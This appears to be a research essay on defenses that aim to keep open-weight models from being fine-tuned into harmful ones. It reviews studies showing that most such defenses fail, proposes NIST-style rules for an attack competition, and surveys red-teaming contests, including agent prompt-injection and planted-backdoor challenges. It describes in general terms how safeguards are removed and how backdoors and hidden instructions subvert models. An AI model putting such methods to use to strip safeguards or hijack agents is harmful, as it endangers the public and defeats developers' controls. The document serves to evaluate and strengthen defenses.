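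Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models, using the settings the designers recommended. On two of the models, four of the defenses left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended figure. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses severely damaged the general ability of the Llama models and still provided very little protection, since attackers could push average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

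The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, the only kind several of their designers had considered. When Hossain and colleagues tuned one defense, Booster, specifically for that attack, it cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above however they tuned the defenses.

The paper's February 2026 abstract named Triplet, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, as a leading defense. The later version, which calls the method CRL, reports an average score of 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as for the undefended model. The method did help with accidental loss, lowering the score from 0.35 to 0.26, but the later version concludes overall that defenses largely fail.

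TamperBench tunes each attack's settings to each model but doesn't design new attacks for particular defenses, so it may understate the worst case. It may also overstate how well some attacks work, because its main test of general ability has only 140 questions. That gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so some attacks counted as successful may have damaged the model more than the rules allowed. Most of the models were small, although early tests on two with 32 and 70 billion parameters found them about as easy to tamper with. The defenses in the study all aim to preserve refusals, so the results do not cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge altogether.

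### Fine-tuning for longer

Another survey, *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), classified fifteen defenses by strategy. Twelve, including RepNoise and TAR, try to prevent harmful fine-tuning from making any progress. The other three let it succeed but make the model lose its general ability in the process. All fifteen prepare the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes a small change to the weights or trains for a short time, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits.

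In the first version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues reported that a single adaptive attack broke every kind of defense. The revised version, renamed *A Few Steps Further*, concludes that in most cases the defenses "delay malicious fine-tuning rather than prevent it".

In the revised paper, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defenses to four models and attacked each combination with ordinary harmful fine-tuning at three strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the undefended models in the same way as controls, and measured harmfulness at 21 points during each attack. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise at about the same stage as it did in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest attack, all six defended models finished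 within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score.

Although harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, the smallest increase was 0.022, which hardly counts as breaking the defense. One defense, VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment), kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout every attack. But even before the attacks, the protected model scored only 42.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. On another model, Qwen3, the strongest attack on VAA raised harmfulness to 0.241 but cut general ability from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker would have ended up with a poor model. Under a rule that limits how much ability an attacked model may lose, at least some of the 72 runs would probably count in the defense's favor.

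Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and one form of attack, and that they tested no defense that works by removing harmful information, as RepNoise does. They also cannot say whether VAA would protect Zephyr against a longer attack. They ran each combination only once, and the five-run tests of RepNoise and TAR had shown how much results can vary between runs. This paper and TamperBench both revised a prominent conclusion within a year, so a competition would need to check its attackers' claims as carefully as its defenders'.

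### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Designers of defenses report much more resistance than outside testers find. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which observed that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. The best figure confirmed by second parties was several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues also found that researchers could consistently undo earlier defenses within several hundred steps or fewer. Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers, so these judgments are not independent. Steps are also a rough unit, because a single step may use a few training examples or a great many, but this doesn't explain a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. The "hundreds" in TAR's revised abstract is in the same range as the confirmed figure.

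*Deep Ignorance* makes the most impressive claim that has not been refuted, and it concerns a model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats, then trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first looked for suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that the filter removed fewer harmless ones. The stricter version used only the terms and removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

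The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. Harmless fine-tuning didn't raise their biosecurity scores either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a common defense, applied after training, that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text. RepNoise and TAR had also failed this kind of test, because training on unrelated material brought the harmful behavior or knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues also dealt with the flaw in the exam by dropping the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

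These are still the designers' own tests, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. They also report that a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a document that contained the answer. Filtering appears to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The models were also small and less capable than others of their size, and the exam measured only a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

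O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. An attacker who can run a hundred steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think the real obstacle may be finding good training data, and note that the WMDP datasets and exam cost more than $200,000 to produce. That seems plausible, but publishing a suitable dataset would largely remove this obstacle.

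Tampering that involves no training at all also defeats several safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports.

Researchers are still proposing defenses of the older kind. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates attacks during training, as TAR does, but makes them longer. To limit the computation this takes, it records the total change δ that a simulated attack makes to the weights and reuses it for many training steps. The model learns to give safe answers with both its own weights θ and the altered weights θ + δ.

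According to the abstract, PATCHER reduces the success rate of attacks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, compared with the next-best method. All three figures come from the most favorable of the three attack datasets the designers used. Across the nine combinations of dataset and benchmark, attacks on PATCHER succeeded between 16% and 71% of the time. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine, although that may partly reflect how a rival team implemented it. PATCHER did better than ordinary training in every case, sometimes by a wide margin. But an attacker can choose the most effective dataset, and on the combination where PATCHER did worst, it lowered the success rate only from 76% to 71%.

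## What a submission must claim and contain

PATCHER's designers, like those of most fine-tuning defenses, chose which attacks to run and which benchmarks to report. NIST gave the designers of post-quantum algorithms much less freedom. Its 2016 call for proposals listed what every submission had to contain, defined what would count as an attack, and set the scale submitters had to use to rate their own designs.

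### What NIST asked for

The first item was a complete written specification. According to NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation*, it had to include every operation, equation and table a programmer would need to implement the algorithm, along with the reasons for important design decisions. Submitters also had to explain where any constants came from, because a designer can hide a back door in numbers that look arbitrary.

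NIST also required two working programs. The first, the reference implementation, put clarity ahead of speed and had to include comments tying the code to the specification. The second showed how fast the algorithm could run. Submitters included "known answer tests" with the programs. These are files of sample inputs with the correct outputs. If an algorithm used random values, the submitter fixed them for the test so that the same input always gave the same output. Anyone who wrote their own version of the algorithm could then use the tests to check it for errors.

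Most of these algorithms have adjustable sizes, and larger sizes are usually slower but harder to break. A particular choice of sizes is called a parameter set. Submitters had to claim one of five strength categories for each parameter set, which NIST defined by comparison with its existing standards, and justify the claim. NIST advised them to be somewhat conservative, especially if the best known attack on their kind of design had recently been improved to need much less computation. They also had to summarize the known attacks, estimate the computation each would take, and describe their scheme's limitations. NIST encouraged them to include weaker parameter sets too, on which analysts could carry out attacks that would be infeasible at full strength.

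NIST defined what counted as a break rather than leaving it to submitters. For digital signatures, NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* describes an attacker who can obtain genuine signatures on messages they choose and wins by forging a signature on a new one. When estimating strength, submitters could assume that the attacker sees at most 2⁶⁴ signatures.

The package also had to include signed statements about patents and licensing. Moody (2018) reminded participants in *Signed Statements* that NIST did not object in principle to patented algorithms but would consider anything that might hinder adoption. He asked them to judge all first-round submissions on technical merit. The statements bound only their signers, and NIST later had to deal with third-party patent claims, particularly against the lattice-based candidates.

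### How NIST screened and judged the packages

*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes NIST's three criteria, of which security was the most important and cost the second. Cost covers speed, memory, and the size of the keys and signatures that users have to transmit. The third criterion, "algorithm and implementation characteristics", covers flexibility, simplicity and ease of adoption. Simplicity also matters for security. NIST considers simple schemes easier to understand, and it is wary of designs produced by repeatedly patching broken ones.

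NIST first checked whether each package was "complete and proper". The deadline was November 30, 2017. Teams that submitted at least two months early would hear about any deficiencies by the end of October and could still fix them, according to NIST's *Requirements for the Submission Packages* (2017). A complete package contained all the required items. Under NIST's *Minimum Acceptability Requirements*, a proper scheme also had to be public, perform at least one of the required functions, come with concrete values for all its parameters, and contain no major component that experts believed a quantum computer could break. NIST did not consider packages that failed this check any further. It also planned to run the submitted code against the known answers, probably before accepting the package.

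NIST received 82 packages, of which 69 passed. When it asked for additional signature schemes in 2023, 40 of the 50 submissions passed. Passing meant only that a submission was ready for analysis. Alagic and colleagues report that later work showed some of the accepted candidates to be weaker than their submitters had claimed.

### The equivalent package for a fine-tuning defense

NIST wrote these rules for cryptography, and they contain nothing about AI models. An organizer could adapt them to fine-tuning defenses roughly as follows:

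| What NIST required | Possible equivalent for a fine-tuning defense |
|---|---|
| Specification and design rationale | A full description of the method and of why it should work |
| Reference code | The training code that turns an ordinary model into a defended one |
| Known answer tests | Defended models, with scores that the organizer can reproduce |
| Claimed strength of each parameter set | The attack budget that each version of the defense should withstand |
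| Known attacks and their estimated cost | Every attack the designers tried, including those that worked, and what each cost |
| Performance analysis | The computation needed to apply the defense, and the general ability the model loses |
| Statements on patents and licensing | Permission to run and alter the code and models and to publish attacks on them |

Two people who run the same cipher on the same input get the same output, but two training runs rarely produce identical weights, so the organizer would have to accept scores within a stated range. The licensing row matters because a defended model also carries the license of the model it started from, and some attackers may be unable to accept its terms. Qi and colleagues, who worked at Princeton and Google, note that the Princeton authors performed all the evaluations of Llama models. They don't explain why, but an organizer would want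 to know before choosing base models that some attackers can't use.

NIST's ranking of the criteria needs a larger change. NIST can weigh speed against security because a slow cipher still encrypts correctly. But attacks on a model defended against fine-tuning may fail because the model has lost general ability, just as a useless file of random numbers would resist almost any fine-tuning.

The organizer should probably set a minimum level of general ability, test every defended model against it during screening, and reject the ones that fall short. Both TAR models that Qi and colleagues tested would probably have been rejected, because they could hardly solve any school mathematics problems. The closest parallel in cryptography is an encryption scheme that occasionally produces a message the correct key can't open. NIST's *Cost (Evaluation Criteria)* requires submitters to state how often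 this happens and analyze how it affects security, and a scheme that fails more often than claimed does not meet the minimum requirements for entry.

### Writing a claim that someone can refute

A typical claim for a fine-tuning defense might read:

> Our method makes open-weight models robust to malicious fine-tuning while preserving their usefulness.

Nobody can refute a claim of tamper resistance that doesn't specify how much computation an attacker may use or how much damage to the model is allowed. If an attack succeeds, the designers can reply that it used too much computation or damaged the model too badly to count, and they may well be right.

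A testable claim has to settle four things in advance: which changes to the weights are in scope, the attack budget, the harmful ability that the attacker must not obtain, and how much general ability the released model keeps. Let M be an ordinary model, T the defense, and s the random seed for the training run, so that the defended model is θ = T(M, s). The inequality for tamper resistance already limits the harm that any attack within the budget can produce. A refutable claim also needs a limit, γ, on how much general ability, G, the defense itself may cost:

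G(M) − G(θ) ≤ γ.

This condition excludes the file of random numbers. With made-up figures, the whole claim might read:

> This claim covers the submitted code when applied to any of the three listed base models. An attacker may then fine-tune the weights by any method, using at most 2,000 hours of processor time and 20 million tokens of text across all attempts. No resulting model will score above 40% on the organizer's exam in the restricted subject, unless its general ability has also fallen by more than five points. Before any attack, the defended model's general ability is within two points of the control model's. We claim nothing about merging models, deleting parts of the network, or documents supplied in the prompt.

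This is longer and much less impressive, but one attacked model can show that it is false.

Each detail addresses an omission that has caused trouble before. The words "by any method" matter because TAR's designers did not stress in their security claims that parameter-efficient fine-tuning had defeated it. Qi and colleagues argue that if attackers may use that technique, its success could count as a failure of the defense. A designer filling in the form above would have to admit the failure or openly exclude the technique, and excluding it would look odd because it usually takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning. RepNoise's stated threat model covered fine-tuning in general, but Qi and colleagues found that the main tests used only a limited range of settings, a restriction the threat model did not mention.

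The budget covers all attempts combined because a limit on each attempt would allow unlimited retries, and repeating an attack was enough to defeat both defenses. The budget is not measured in fine-tuning steps because a step can be large or small.

The organizer would need to check the 40% threshold, which has to be above the score a model can reach without the knowledge. On the WMDP biosecurity questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so attackers could "break" the defense without recovering any of that knowledge.

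Designers shouldn't choose all of these figures. If they did, one team might claim resistance to 100 hours of computation and another to 10 million tokens of text, and nobody could tell which defense was stronger. NIST avoided this by defining what counted as an attack and setting the strength categories itself, then letting submitters choose which category to claim. The organizer of an AI competition could similarly publish a few standard budgets and one set of tests. A team with an unusual defense could still add its own claim.

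### What a safe rating can and cannot justify

Such a limited claim can still be useful. The TL-15 rating for safes, for example, lets a shop owner compare 15 minutes of resistance with the time a guard takes to respond to an alarm. The rating is probably sufficient if the guard arrives within ten minutes, but not if the guard takes an hour.

Real attackers ignore the limits. This is mostly not a problem for NIST's limits, because they are so generous. An attacker who collected a billion signatures every second would need almost 600 years to reach 2⁶⁴. But many companies and governments could exceed a limit of 2,000 hours of processor time in an afternoon by using more processors.

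The comparison with safes also overstates the protection that fine-tuning defenses offer, in two ways. First, a fifteen-minute delay matters to a burglar because someone may turn up, but nobody will interrupt an attacker working on a downloaded model. The defense has to require more of something else, such as money, skill or suitable training data, than the attacker has. Second, burglars have to open each safe separately, whereas the first person to defeat a model's safeguards can publish the result for everyone. A developer should therefore compare the claimed budget with the resources of the most capable attacker who is likely to attempt the attack and share the result, rather than with those of the average user.

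This makes resistance to low-budget attacks unconvincing as protection against deliberate misuse, but claims of such resistance can still be useful. A developer deciding whether to publish a model would like to know if removing its safeguards costs $100 or $1 million, even though some attackers can afford either. Qi and colleagues also see value in safeguards that survive only ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning, provided the designers describe them that way. A competition could accept such claims in a separate category.

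Organizers should also record attacks that exceed the budget. NIST reserved the right to consider attacks that used more than 2⁶⁴ signatures. The organizer of an AI competition could similarly publish a successful over-budget attack without ruling the claim false, so that developers learn roughly what budget defeats the protection.

### Testing a method instead of a single model

Most papers on fine-tuning defenses come with one or two defended models, if any. An attack competition needs more, starting with an undefended control model. Attackers need it to check that their attacks work at all, and the organizer needs it to measure how much the defense reduced the model's abilities. Attackers could cheat by copying weights from the control, so the rules would have to forbid it.

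The training code matters because a defended model may resist attack by luck. Suppose a method produces a resistant model only one time in ten. A team that trains 20 models has an 88% chance of getting at least one that resists, and it can submit that model, honestly believing that the settings are right. If the organizer reruns the code three times with new random seeds, the chance that all three models resist is one in a thousand.

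Two models made with the same method can differ a lot, as two TAR models did. The second was no longer sensitive to the format of exam questions, as the first had been, but it wrote more nonsense. Qi and colleagues asked both models 100 harmless biology questions and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is high when the text is hard for another language model to predict, as nonsense is. The undefended model's answers scored 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. A judge would have criticized the safeguard after seeing only the first model, but the side effects after seeing only the second. The designers had corrected the training data in between, so luck alone doesn't explain the difference. But users of the method will also train on different data, so a verdict on one model may not apply to theirs.

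A defense's results can also depend on the base model, as TAR's did in TamperBench. A package should therefore include defended versions of several base models, and the organizer could apply the defense code to one more that the designers had not seen. The package could also include a small or deliberately weakened version, similar to NIST's weaker parameter sets, on which attackers with little computing power could try out ideas. This version would be only a practice target, since nobody knows how well results on a weakened defense predict results on the full one.

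### Small teams and secret methods

These requirements could exclude the people a competition most needs, because meeting them can take a lot of computation. A cryptographer can write and test a reference implementation on an ordinary computer, but testing a defense on three base models with three seeds each already takes nine training runs. Defenses that simulate attacks during training, as TAR does, need far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Data filtering is even harder to retest, because running the filter takes little computation but someone would have to train another model from scratch.

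Dropping the requirement would favor models that did well by luck, so it seems better for the organizer to pay for the extra training. A team would submit its code, one defended model and the control. The organizer would train the other models, perhaps only for defenses that had survived some initial attacks. For filtering, it might have to use smaller models and accept weaker evidence. It could also copy NIST's early check for missing items, which takes little work and mostly helps first-time teams.

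A company might prefer to keep its defense secret, either for commercial reasons or because publication would help attackers. The second reason has some merit, since knowing about a hidden check helped the attackers in one of the tests by Nasr and colleagues. But a developer can't withdraw the weights if the secret gets out. NIST refused classified and proprietary submissions. An AI competition should likewise refuse submissions that keep the method or its code secret, because attackers may fail against a secret defense only because they didn't know where to look.

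Whether a submission should include its training data is harder to decide. Some defenses learn from examples of the material they are supposed to suppress, and the organizer can't reproduce those defenses without the examples. If the material is dangerous, publishing the complete submission could give attackers data they would otherwise struggle to find.

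## Testing without spreading dangerous knowledge

A successful attack on a defended model can itself produce a dangerous model, which adds to the problem of dangerous training data. Cryptographers hardly ever face this, because a signature forged during a competition is on a test message, under a scheme that nobody relies on yet. But an attacker who defeats a fine-tuning defense has a working model that answers the requests the defense should have blocked. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users can then download the altered model. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, according to Casper and colleagues, and nobody can recall them.

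The added harm from a successful attack depends on the base model. If the undefended control model is already public, an attack that only restores the defended model to the control's level adds no capability beyond what is already available. The danger comes from attackers who train the model on knowledge the control lacks, and from attacks that also work on more capable models with the same defense. The simplest precaution is therefore to use models much less capable than the best public ones. However, results on weak models may not apply to stronger ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size.

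### Refusal of harmful requests

The simplest test is to send an attacked model harmful requests and see whether it refuses. *A Few Steps Further* used 1,000 prompts from an existing public collection, and a second model scored how useful each answer would be to the person asking. Models that comply with such generic requests are already easy to find, so making one more model comply adds little danger.

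This shows whether a trained behavior has survived, but not what the model could do if it complied. OpenAI found a large difference between the two when it attacked gpt-oss. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it stopped refusing and scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused a test, but without hints it failed every exercise on a simulated network. Refusals alone would have made the model look safer in biology than in cybersecurity, although it was much more capable in biology.

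Refusals also don't reliably show whether knowledge has been removed. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR weakened a model's refusals because the training to remove biological knowledge made the model forget its earlier training to refuse.

### Multiple-choice exams

To test whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge, most researchers use WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information, and the designers removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. Later versions have about 3,670 questions, so an organizer would have to specify which version the competition uses.

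WMDP is fairly safe to use in public because ordinary open models already do well on it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four that score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. But a high score is weak evidence of danger. One of the four, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86%, yet OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even a version fine-tuned for harm did not reach the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

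A low score on WMDP is weak evidence of safety. Qi and colleagues nearly doubled one TAR model's score just by changing the question format, and they conclude that WMDP accuracy sometimes doesn't reflect what a model has unlearned. For instance, a model may lose the ability to pick the right letter but still be able to give the answer in its own words.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the guessable questions from the biology exam, which left 868 of 1,273. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. One attack, which altered the filtered models' internal representations, raised their scores surprisingly far on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had taught the models tricks for multiple-choice exams. An organizer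 who used only the multiple-choice version might have declared the defense broken.

Exam scores are also a poor guide to what people can do with a model's help. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. The benefit was less clear in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated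 that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones may help more.

This is less of a problem for a competition than for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a competition can use an exam that doesn't predict whether someone could build a weapon. Its organizers do need to know whether a defense that stops a model from relearning the exam material would also stop it from relearning something dangerous, and neither of these experiments tests that.

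### Harmless subjects as stand-ins

Another option is to remove knowledge of a harmless subject in the same way as dangerous knowledge and challenge attackers to recover it. Unlearning researchers already do something similar. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tests one method on passages from the Harry Potter books, BBC News articles and WMDP.

If the subject is harmless, attackers can publish their data, code and altered models, and the organizer can ask difficult open-ended questions and grade complete answers instead of using multiple choice. The organizer could also choose the subject after submissions close and then apply each team's code to it, so that no team could tune its defense to it in advance.

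Success on a harmless subject may not carry over to a dangerous one. A model can forget a novel's plot without losing much else, but biosecurity overlaps heavily with ordinary biology. The second TAR model's nonsense about microbiology shows how hard the two can be to separate. The kind of material also matters. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for some niche scientific topics. A good stand-in would probably be a technical subject closely connected to knowledge the model must keep, such as ceramic glaze chemistry for a model that must remain good at chemistry.

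Some harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge would make the test too hard for the defense. If a model is defended by leaving out knowledge, the defense may depend on good texts about the dangerous subject being scarce. But if the stand-in is a popular novel, anyone can get the text. The organizer could compensate by limiting how much text about the stand-in attackers may use.

There is little evidence on how well results on stand-ins predict results on dangerous knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* used a different base model for each kind of text, so differences between its results can't be attributed to the subject alone. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that its safe proxies were necessary but limit how far its findings apply. An organizer could collect better evidence by testing several defenses and attacks on both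 a stand-in and WMDP, using the same base model, and checking whether the defenses rank in the same order.

### Real hazards, tested in private

The remaining option is for a small, vetted group to test dangerous abilities directly. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example. Before releasing the model, the company's researchers simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

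In OpenAI's own tests, the attacked model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the biology measures. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. Fine-tuning barely improved its cybersecurity skills. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the risk from existing open models, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead.

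Even this study mostly used benign proxies, which measured important steps in causing harm rather than the whole process. OpenAI also acknowledged that it might have underestimated the worst case, because its training data was limited and its software tools were simple. But it didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI also points out that if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already public, a series of small steps can still lead to a very dangerous model.

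Outsiders can't easily check such work. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that most leading AI companies now run biosecurity evaluations but keep them proprietary. Developers can bring in outside testers without opening the tests to everyone. In a framework that Z.AI staff helped write, Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners examined Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before the company published the weights. But a small group will try fewer ideas than an open field of attackers, and the work involved would limit how many defenses it could examine. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues alone took 39 four-hour sessions. A competition could reserve private tests for the few defenses that survive the public ones, mainly to check whether the public results carry over.

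### What to publish

Researchers who attack defended models already differ in how much they publish. Qi and colleagues released their code after contacting the designers of RepNoise and TAR to check that it reimplemented those methods correctly. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back the texts they had filtered out. Zloczower and colleagues released neither the defended nor the attacked models and reported only aggregate scores, not harmful answers. However, their released code covers the training, so a skilled developer could rebuild the models, and withholding them mainly stops people who can only download and run what others have made.

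OpenAI disclosed the least. It did not release the attacked weights and described its procedure only in general terms, arguing that at this level of detail the benefits of transparency outweighed the help to attackers. That seems reasonable for a company testing its own model before release, but nobody else can repeat the attack to check how strong it was. In a competition, where a successful attack can eliminate someone's submission, at least the designers need a way to check the attack.

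Security researchers often delay publishing a software flaw so that the company has time to fix it before attackers learn of it. A delay would achieve less here because nobody can fix the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A short delay would still give the designers time to check the result, and the organizer time to warn any developer about to release a model with the same defense.

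The publication rules could depend on the test material. For a harmless stand-in, attackers could publish everything immediately. For WMDP, they might publish code and scores but give the attacked model only to the organizer. The organizer could then ask another team to confirm the result. For real hazards, the organizer would probably publish only the verdict and a general description of the attack.

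### Would a public contest train attackers?

A competition would reward people for getting better at removing safeguards, and some of what they learned would help others remove them for harmful purposes. Cryptographers answer this kind of objection with a principle from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy had a full description of it. If a design depends on secrecy, its users may never discover its flaws, because the people who would have reported them cannot examine it.

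The record of fine-tuning defenses supports this reply. A malicious user could have defeated RepNoise or TAR without any contest, just by repeating the designers' own attacks. However, a developer who had read only the original papers might have released a dangerous model, believing the defense would hold.

But the reply is weaker for AI models than for ciphers. Kerckhoffs could give away the design because the security lay in a key, which users can keep secret and replace. An open-weight model has no key, and the attacker holds all of it. Users of a broken cipher can also switch to another, although messages recorded earlier remain exposed. A developer can publish a corrected model, but as Tse and colleagues note, an update works only if people adopt it, and an attacker has no reason to. There may also be no better defense to switch to. Many published attacks on ciphers need far more computation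 than anyone has, but an attack that wins this competition would work within a budget that real attackers might have.

Defenders therefore benefit most from learning of a weakness before a release, when a developer can still hold the model back. This is a good reason to test defenses early, on weak models, and to keep attacks on powerful published models out of the contest. Someone might still break a winning defense after a developer has released a powerful model that relies on it. Publishing the attack would warn other developers, but it would also show attackers how to defeat the defense on every copy already in circulation. The organizer should probably announce that the defense has failed and keep the attack method private, even though attackers would learn from the announcement that an attack exists.

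## Who attacks, with what access and for what reward

As of December 6, 2026, nobody appears to have held or announced an open contest in which people try to remove safeguards from published weights by retraining them. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 16 competitions this year, and SaTML's *Competitions* lists four for the 2026 program of a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. None of the 20 concerns tamper resistance. The TamperBench study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest, but its designers chose and ran all the attacks themselves, so an organizer would have to borrow from contests that tested something else.

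### Contests that stop short of the weights

OpenAI came close to holding such a competition in August 2025. On the day it published its gpt-oss models, it opened a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding unreported flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Entrants could download and examine the weights, but according to *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), a summary of the rules, they could not retrain or alter them. OpenAI did the retraining itself, in a fine-tuning study it published the same day.

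The contest lasted three weeks and drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method, and an exact repeat of a known flaw earned nothing for novelty. Rewarding novelty makes sense for a developer who wants to hear about new problems, but a finding's novelty has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Qi and colleagues undermined the claims for RepNoise and TAR largely by repeating the designers' own attacks, which would have scored badly under these rules.

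OpenAI also set the scope and supplied three of the seven judges. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but asked who decides which risks count and whether the findings lead to any changes. An organizer with no model in the contest could answer these questions more easily.

In other contests, participants can change what a model reads but not the model itself. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, ran one in which people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyze the results with the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and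 that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

Amazon went further and deliberately kept the weights from the attackers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company selected and funded ten university teams. Five built programs that attacked AI coding assistants, and five tried to make the assistants safe. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000. Amazon trained a new base model for the defenders because attackers would soon have recognized a public one and could then have studied its weights. It reduced a defender's score if the assistant became less useful, and an attacker's score if the successful attacks were too similar. The usefulness penalty would suit a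 contest on weights, but the similarity penalty has the same drawback as OpenAI's novelty score, since one attack is enough to refute a worst-case claim.

Entrants in the Anti-Backdoor Challenge, held at SaTML in 2026, repair altered models instead of attacking them. They receive models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and try to suppress the bad behavior without losing useful abilities, according to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. The final results, published in February, list nine teams (Anti-BAD Challenge, 2026). The winner scored 90.98%, above the 87.45% of a reference model that had never had a backdoor, while three teams did worse than the simple method the organizers had supplied. Teams submitted only the repaired models' answers, not the models, so nobody could test whether the repairs would survive an attack.

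Other contests ask entrants to remove information from models or defend them. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) asked entrants to make language models unlearn sensitive information. The U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge* set a similar task for image generators and asked for unlearning that withstands hostile prompts. In AI Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs*, defenders had to leave the model's weights unchanged.

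The best-known early contest of attackers against defenders took place at NeurIPS in 2017. Researchers at Google Brain invited teams to submit programs that altered images, programs that tried to classify the altered images correctly, or both, and then ran the attacks against the defenses. Attackers could not study the specific defenses they would face. The defense that came second out of 107 combined adversarial training with random changes to each image's size and position. Athalye and colleagues soon defeated those random changes completely with an attack designed for them. A contest on weights that ran a fixed set of attack programs against each submission could produce equally misleading results.

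### A contest whose organizer knew the answer

Jane Street, a trading firm, gave attackers the weights for a different purpose: it had planted backdoors in three very large language models and challenged the public to find them. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that entrants received the complete weights, online access to the running models, and a much smaller model to practice on. About 15 people solved the practice model and three solved one of the large ones, according to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Nobody fully solved the other two.

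Finding a backdoor is a different task from undoing a safeguard, but this contest is especially useful as evidence because the organizer knew what was in the models. The attackers had the weights and a reason to look, but they did not find the weakness in two of the models. If those two models had been submitted to a security contest, they would have survived the round.

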